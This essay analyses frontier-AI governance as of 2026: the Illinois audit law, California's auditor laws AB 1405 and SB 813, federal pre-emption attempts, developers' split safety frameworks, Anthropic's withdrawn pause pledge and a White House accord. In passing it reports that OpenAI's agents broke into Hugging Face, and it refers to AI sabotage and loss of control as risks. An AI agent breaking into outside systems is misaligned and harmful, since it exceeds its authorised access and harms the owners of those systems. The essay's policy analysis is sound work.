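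A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. The developer does not have to adopt the recommendations, and neither the auditor nor the agency can suspend a model. The attorney general can use the findings to sue the developer, with the same maximum penalties as in New York. Skipping the audit is itself a violation, so a developer that does so to avoid a bad report can still be penalized.

### California regulates the auditors

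Two California laws took their final form on 9 September 2026. The first requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct an audit of the internal controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law.

A registered auditor must be independent and competent, and must not check its own work. It cannot assign anyone who, as an employee of the client, had a major role in the audited activity during the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply for one right after finishing a favourable report.

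Under AB 1405, the auditor must report whether the company has followed its own safety protocols, if they fall within the scope of the audit, and must disclose gaps in the evidence. The report goes to the company, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 53 requires frontier developers to have an audit. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and can refer the case to the attorney general.

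The second law is SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028, the state must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Applicants must show that they are competent, explain their methods and manage conflicts of interest. The company being assessed may pay them, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

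These organisations might well judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, since their designated expertise is in risk. However, hiring one is voluntary, and a developer does not need the organisation's approval to release a model, even after a damning assessment. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the standards under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

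Earlier versions of SB 813 went much further. The earlier digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe private bodies, designated by the attorney general, that would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from those that failed their requirements. A developer sued for injury or property damage would have had a legal presumption in its favour if its model was certified. The California State Assembly later analysed a version with an "advanced safety standard" for models that substantially exceeded minimum requirements. Both provisions were later dropped. Certification would have been closer to Braithwaite's idea of ratification than anything in the enacted state laws, but he wanted a public agency to judge a company's rules, and under SB 813 private bodies would have judged its models.

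Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. That description is fair if "framework" means a way of recognising assessors. The law does not require independent assessments of frontier models.

| Scheme | Does a framework exist? | Does the developer follow it? | Is it adequate? |
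|---|---|---|---|
| New York registration | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Illinois audit | Checked | Checked | Not checked directly |
| Audit under AB 1405 | Checked if within scope | Checked if within scope | No duty to check |
| Assessment under SB 813 | Optional | Optional | Optional, with no power to block a release |

Illinois therefore has enforced self-regulation with verification but without ratification. California's two laws add a form of accreditation, but it applies to the checkers, whereas Black's accredited variant applies to the rules and compliance with them. Designation under SB 813 is the clearer case, because the state will assess applicants' competence. AB 1405's register is closer to a public list with a code of conduct, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

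### How much an audit changes

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a step beyond self-reported compliance and part of a broader shift towards independent verification. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this view, because outsiders had only OpenAI's published documents and its own explanation of them. An auditor under the Illinois law would have had access to internal records and been required to decide whether OpenAI had departed from its framework. The public would then have had a signed report from someone other than the company or its critics.

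Regular audits should also make developers more careful beforehand. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, an audit raises the expected penalty for ignoring a plan, even if the maximum fine stays the same, because the firm is more likely to get caught. Staff who want to delay a release can also warn management that the decision will appear in next year's report.

The objection is that an auditor can hold a developer only to what it chose to promise. For example, one developer might promise to test its monitoring system every week and miss two weeks, while another promises to test "as appropriate" and does so once a year. The auditor may have to report a deviation by the first developer but could easily give the second a clean report. A customer who read only the summaries might choose the second developer's model, though its safeguards were tested far less.

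SB 53 already gives developers an incentive to write vague promises, and audits can therefore strengthen it. Detailed records of an auditor's methods might help, since readers could see how little there was to check. Illinois requires the report to describe those methods, but developers can redact the report, and few customers will read the description. On balance, the audit improves monitoring, but it does not make the framework a stronger type of rule. The developer still writes, approves and amends the text, and an auditor's opinion that a promise is too weak has no legal effect.

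### Federal attempts to override state law

All of this depends on Congress and the courts leaving the state laws in place. A valid federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would pre-empt existing and future state AI laws.

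An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and a recommendation to Congress has no legal force by itself. CSIS reported no federal AI framework in place by June 2026, and Congress does not appear to have passed a pre-emption law by early October. Six companies accepted outside auditors in a voluntary White House accord in September, but the accord did not replace any legal duty under state law.

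According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it called "reverse federalism". A developer may prefer three similar laws to fifty different ones, and may hope that Congress will copy the requirements it already meets.

If Congress banned state rules for frontier models without replacing them, the American duties to write a framework, follow it and undergo an audit would disappear. Even if its text stayed the same, a framework would again be a company policy in the United States, backed only by general law. The EU's rules would still apply to models on the European market. If Congress adopted the states' approach with the Illinois audit, the framework would stay in the same category and a federal authority would probably take over enforcement.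 A federal law that only required companies to publish their frameworks would remove both the audit requirement and the penalty for breaking the commitments in them.

Illinois's emergency management agency must list federal laws or guidance that match the Illinois Act, including its audit requirement. A developer can then declare that it will follow one of those instead of the Act, and it violates the Act if it fails to do so. New York and California accept federal substitutes only for incident reporting.

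### The sample commitment with an auditor

Suppose the developer in the sample commitment releases its model in Illinois in March 2028, after the promised monitoring system has failed its tests. Its auditor starts work in the autumn and delivers a report in December. With access to the test results and the record of the release decision, the auditor should easily find the breach. The report must describe it as a material deviation and give the company's explanation. The public would see a redacted version by January 2029, ten months after the release.

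Unlike the compliance director in Braithwaite's model, the auditor has no duty to alert officials in the meantime. The developer might also redact the details of the failure, arguing that these details would help attackers. That reason could be legitimate while the system was still broken, but the redactions would leave customers with a much less alarming report.

Even certain detection might not change the developer's decision. Suppose the developer breaks the promise and also publishes a misleading report about the monitoring system. If courts treated the report as a second violation, the maximum penalties would be $4 million in Illinois, $4 million in New York and $2 million in California, or $10 million in total. If audits raised the chance of paying that total from one in four to certainty, the expected penalty would rise from $2.5 million to $10 million, which is still less than the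 $50 million in sales the developer would lose by waiting to release the model.

The auditor would be more useful if the developer deleted its promise on the morning of the release. The auditor could not object to the deletion, but it could check whether the developer had changed the rule before the release and had published the new text and a justification within 30 days. It could also compare the justification with internal messages. If the developer claimed that new research had made the safeguard unnecessary, but its managers had written only about losing customers to a competitor, the auditor could report a misleading statement. A developer that admitted its commercial motive could still receive a clean audit.

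## What developers still decide for themselves, 2026

An auditor under the Illinois law will be able to check whether a developer kept its promises, but the developer still decides what to promise and in which document. It can also usually withdraw a promise without anyone's approval, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready.

### Thresholds and safeguards

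CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a model law that Anthropic had proposed. All nine call on developers to have a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. Only the modest bills became law, and they mostly copied existing industry practice. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that duty.

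A developer must therefore have some kind of threshold, but largely decides for itself where to set it. EU law constrains this choice most, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk applies whatever a company's framework contains. California law constrains it only weakly. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause. If a developer set a very high threshold, kept its model below it, and a customer then used the model in an attack, the developer would owe nothing under the Act for the attack itself, and victims would have to rely on other laws.

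The scoring study by Stelling and colleagues gives some idea of how developers have used this freedom. Its benchmark came from a risk management model that Siméon Campos, a member of the team, proposed with others in 2025, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under that model, a company first states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then picks one measurable sign of danger and one measurable sign that its safeguards work. If the danger reaches a certain level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the company pauses if they can't.

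In the sample commitment, the developer could measure danger by the share of well-defended test systems that the model breaks into, and protection by the share of staged attacks that the monitoring system catches.

The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on this model and gave reasons and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. The median total was 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

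| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Total | 18% | 54% |

Immature science can explain only some of this. No company scored well on analysing risk, where the methods may not exist yet. But the gap between the median and the best practice is widest in governance, and a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit without any scientific breakthrough.

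Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet, and none reached 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The criteria called for safeguards against humans losing control of a model, but companies typically described research they hoped to do. Several also measured their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

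The percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers gave credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality, and acknowledged that scoring involved judgement. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for software would choose other criteria. A low score also doesn't mean that a company has broken any law, since a framework can cover all ten of California's subjects and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks were better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account, though legislators were by then using them for accountability.

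### Two documents for one developer

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited the Responsible Scaling Policy as its example of the practices that the law would formalise. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. It still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy".

The two texts cover different dangers. The compliance framework covers cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by AI and loss of control. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for cyber attacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in the voluntary policy, and uses California's definition, which sets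 thresholds for deaths and damage, only in the compliance documents.

OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under that law and the public summary of a separate framework it keeps for the EU code. With the older Preparedness Framework, the company has at least three texts. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for the EU code.

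For the Preparedness Framework, the table draws on the account in Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy, which can go beyond the law | Meeting baseline legal requirements |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, AI that improves itself | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
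| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers for most risks |

The Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, is broader in some ways than the Preparedness Framework. For example, an attack that killed 200 people would count as severe harm under the Frontier Governance Framework but would fall well short of the scale in the Preparedness Framework.

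The legal document is looser about safeguards than the Preparedness Framework, which ties them to its High and Critical levels. The legal document's tiers have no safeguards attached. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until further measures "sufficiently minimize" that risk. OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach exploratory. The EU code calls for measurable levels for that risk, although the full European framework may contain them.

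So OpenAI made its more specific promises in the document that is harder to enforce. This fits the concern that SB 53 rewards vague promises, but it does not prove a motive, because a company writing one document to comply with several laws would probably use general language anyway.

The division could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the Preparedness Framework. If it arose today, OpenAI could reply that the safeguards in question come from a document that SB 53 does not cover. That reply might fail because OpenAI wrote that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, and the legal document refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how the company approves releases. A court might decide that OpenAI had made at least that appendix part of its statutory framework.

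Calling a policy voluntary also doesn't exempt it from the law. California bans frontier developers from making misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, including in their voluntary policies. A developer that calls its policy voluntary may, however, avoid the separate penalty for breaking its framework.

In California, Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document under enforced self-regulation without ratification and another that they can change or abandon much as they could in 2024, so a single label for either company's "framework" is wrong. If a developer publishes only one framework and uses it to comply with SB 53, the whole text is open to enforcement, which gives the developer a reason to split the document.

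### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, does not contain that commitment.

Anthropic replaced it with two sets of measures. The first set, which Anthropic will carry out whatever its competitors do, includes keeping its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they were. The second set consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights is now mostly in the second set.

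Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, but they cover only models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs.

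The policy contains no promise to wait in the case between these, where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it was worried about this case. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

Among its other reasons, Anthropic said it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the tests proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

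Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic expected, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

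According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

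But the old pledge was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traced an escape clause back to the first version, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, makes the same point but concedes that people could easily have taken the pledge as binding.

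Anthropic could therefore defend itself by pointing to the text, but it had put the pledge in the opening summary and the qualification in a footnote. Williams and Freund noted that the company did not correct people who took the pledge at face value.

They also explained why even a conditional pledge had been useful. Breaking it would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead anyway will not get the same reaction. Competitors may also cite the change as a reason to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

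Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused. Keeping the pledge and relying on the escape clause would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its models added, so they thought it was better to be honest. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. It had also promised to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade itself against them, and to report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

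Their argument for honesty is persuasive if Anthropic had to choose between an empty promise and an open withdrawal, but, as they acknowledged, it had other options. It could have set minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve every release above a certain capability. Neither would have depended on what competitors did. The new reports also come mostly from Anthropic, which sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact.

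Later versions tightened the policy in some places and loosened it in others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped promising fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. Since April it has also made clear that it may pause in situations its commitments do not cover, and in version 3.4 it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against one without breaking this statement of intent.

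### What the law could do about the change

No law appears to have prevented Anthropic from dropping the pledge. California requires developers to publish and justify material changes to their statutory frameworks, and Anthropic had chosen its compliance framework as its statutory one. Even if a court had treated the voluntary policy as part of the statutory framework, Anthropic would probably have met this requirement, since it published the new text and its reasons on the day the change took effect. New York's law was not yet in force, and Illinois had not passed one.

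European law offered slightly more protection. If the pledge was part of the framework Anthropic had given the AI Office, the company would have had to notify the office of the change. The office could have asked whether the remaining safeguards were enough, but Anthropic did not need its consent, and the Commission could not fine model providers until August.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensified. Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned one of its commitments. The law makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly, at least if it is in the statutory document, but it does not stop developers from withdrawing one publicly.

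OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework could test this again. Constantin reported in August that the company was replacing the framework after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not appear to have published the replacement by December 2026. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, which OpenAI wrote after creating its Frontier Governance Framework, gives 2025 as the year the Preparedness Framework was last updated. The new rules may well be stricter, given what prompted them. If they are weaker, OpenAI clearly owes California a justification only if it also makes a material change to the Frontier Governance Framework, in which case it has promised to publish its reasons within 30 days, as the law requires.

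### The pledges of September 2026

In September developers also made promises about monitoring. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI put such a scheme into practice in a November pilot with four outside organisations.

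No official appears to have asked for these pledges. Altman's promise followed a competitor's example, much as OpenAI's first framework had in 2023. If one applies Black's types to single companies, the pledges are voluntary self-regulation with some verification. The verification is only partial because the company invites the evaluators, agrees the terms with them, and can presumably end the arrangement.

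The White House accord is harder to classify. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

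An agreement that a president signs is not voluntary in Black's sense, because government helped promote it. Like the White House commitments of 2023, the accord is closer to what Australia calls quasi-regulation. It would be coerced self-regulation only if the companies had signed because they feared a law.

President Trump had given developers little reason to fear regulation. About two weeks before the accord was signed, Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that he rejected AI guardrails. On the day of the signing, he promised never to "stifle" AI.

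His administration had also considered compulsory rules that year but backed away from them. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing future models only after they had been "proven" safe. According to CSIS, the order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Companies that had seen this would probably have discounted a later threat from the same White House.

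But a government can pressure companies without a new statute. CSIS also reports that on 12 June the US government used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Any developer could see that officials already had the power to make it lose customers overnight.

Federal investigations were also under way, which gave the companies involved an obvious reason to promise better controls and an outside auditor. The day after the signing, Reuters confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide inquiry (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026), and Axios reported that it had been running for weeks. Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

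This pressure is not quite coercion in Black's sense. The Australian retailers' checkout code had removed the threat of a pricing bill, but signing the accord would not remove the threat from the commission, which enforces existing law. Hawley's inquiry could have led to a bill, but one senator cannot pass a bill alone, and the president might have vetoed it. OpenAI had publicly called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, which a company trying to avoid such rules would be unlikely to do unless it mainly wanted a federal law to replace stricter state ones.

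State law may have mattered more than anything in Washington. Developers large enough to be covered by the Illinois law will have to hire an auditor from 2028 regardless of what they signed at the White House, so promising to hire one added little to their obligations. They might also have hoped that the accord would help persuade Congress to override state laws.

On this evidence, the accord is best described as quasi-regulation, and coercion is possible but unproven. That judgement could change if, for example, it emerged that officials had offered to drop an investigation or delay an export order in return for a signature.

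### The sample commitment after deletion

Suppose the developer in the sample commitment learns in December 2026 that its monitoring system has failed the tests, and on the morning of the release it deletes its promise to wait.

If a developer deletes a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, SB 53 probably does not require it to explain the deletion. If the promise was in its compliance framework, the developer can release the model first and justify the change afterwards. In both cases, the developer avoids the penalty for breaking its framework, provided that the promise no longer appears anywhere in that framework.

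California could have fined the developer for breaking the promise, but the developer can delete it if it does so honestly, which takes at most a page of explanation. As a legal constraint in California, the promise therefore gives the public little protection.

Elsewhere, the deleted text still has some value as evidence for the European Commission and for any customer that copied it into a contract. An outside evaluator working inside the company might learn of the failed tests and the deletion within hours, and could eventually publish its findings under terms like those of OpenAI's pilot. Neither that evaluator nor an auditor under the White House accord could stop the release.

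The remaining penalty for dropping a promise is damage to the developer's reputation. Anthropic's experience is only a rough guide to how serious that would be, because it lost some people's trust when it dropped its pledge but did so before it reached the levels where the hardest safeguards would have applied. A developer that withdrew a promise on the day it came due would look much worse, if people noticed in time. Requiring developers to announce such changes a month in advance would help people notice. The failed tests might still stay secret, but customers, employees and officials would know before the release that the developer was about to withdraw the promise.
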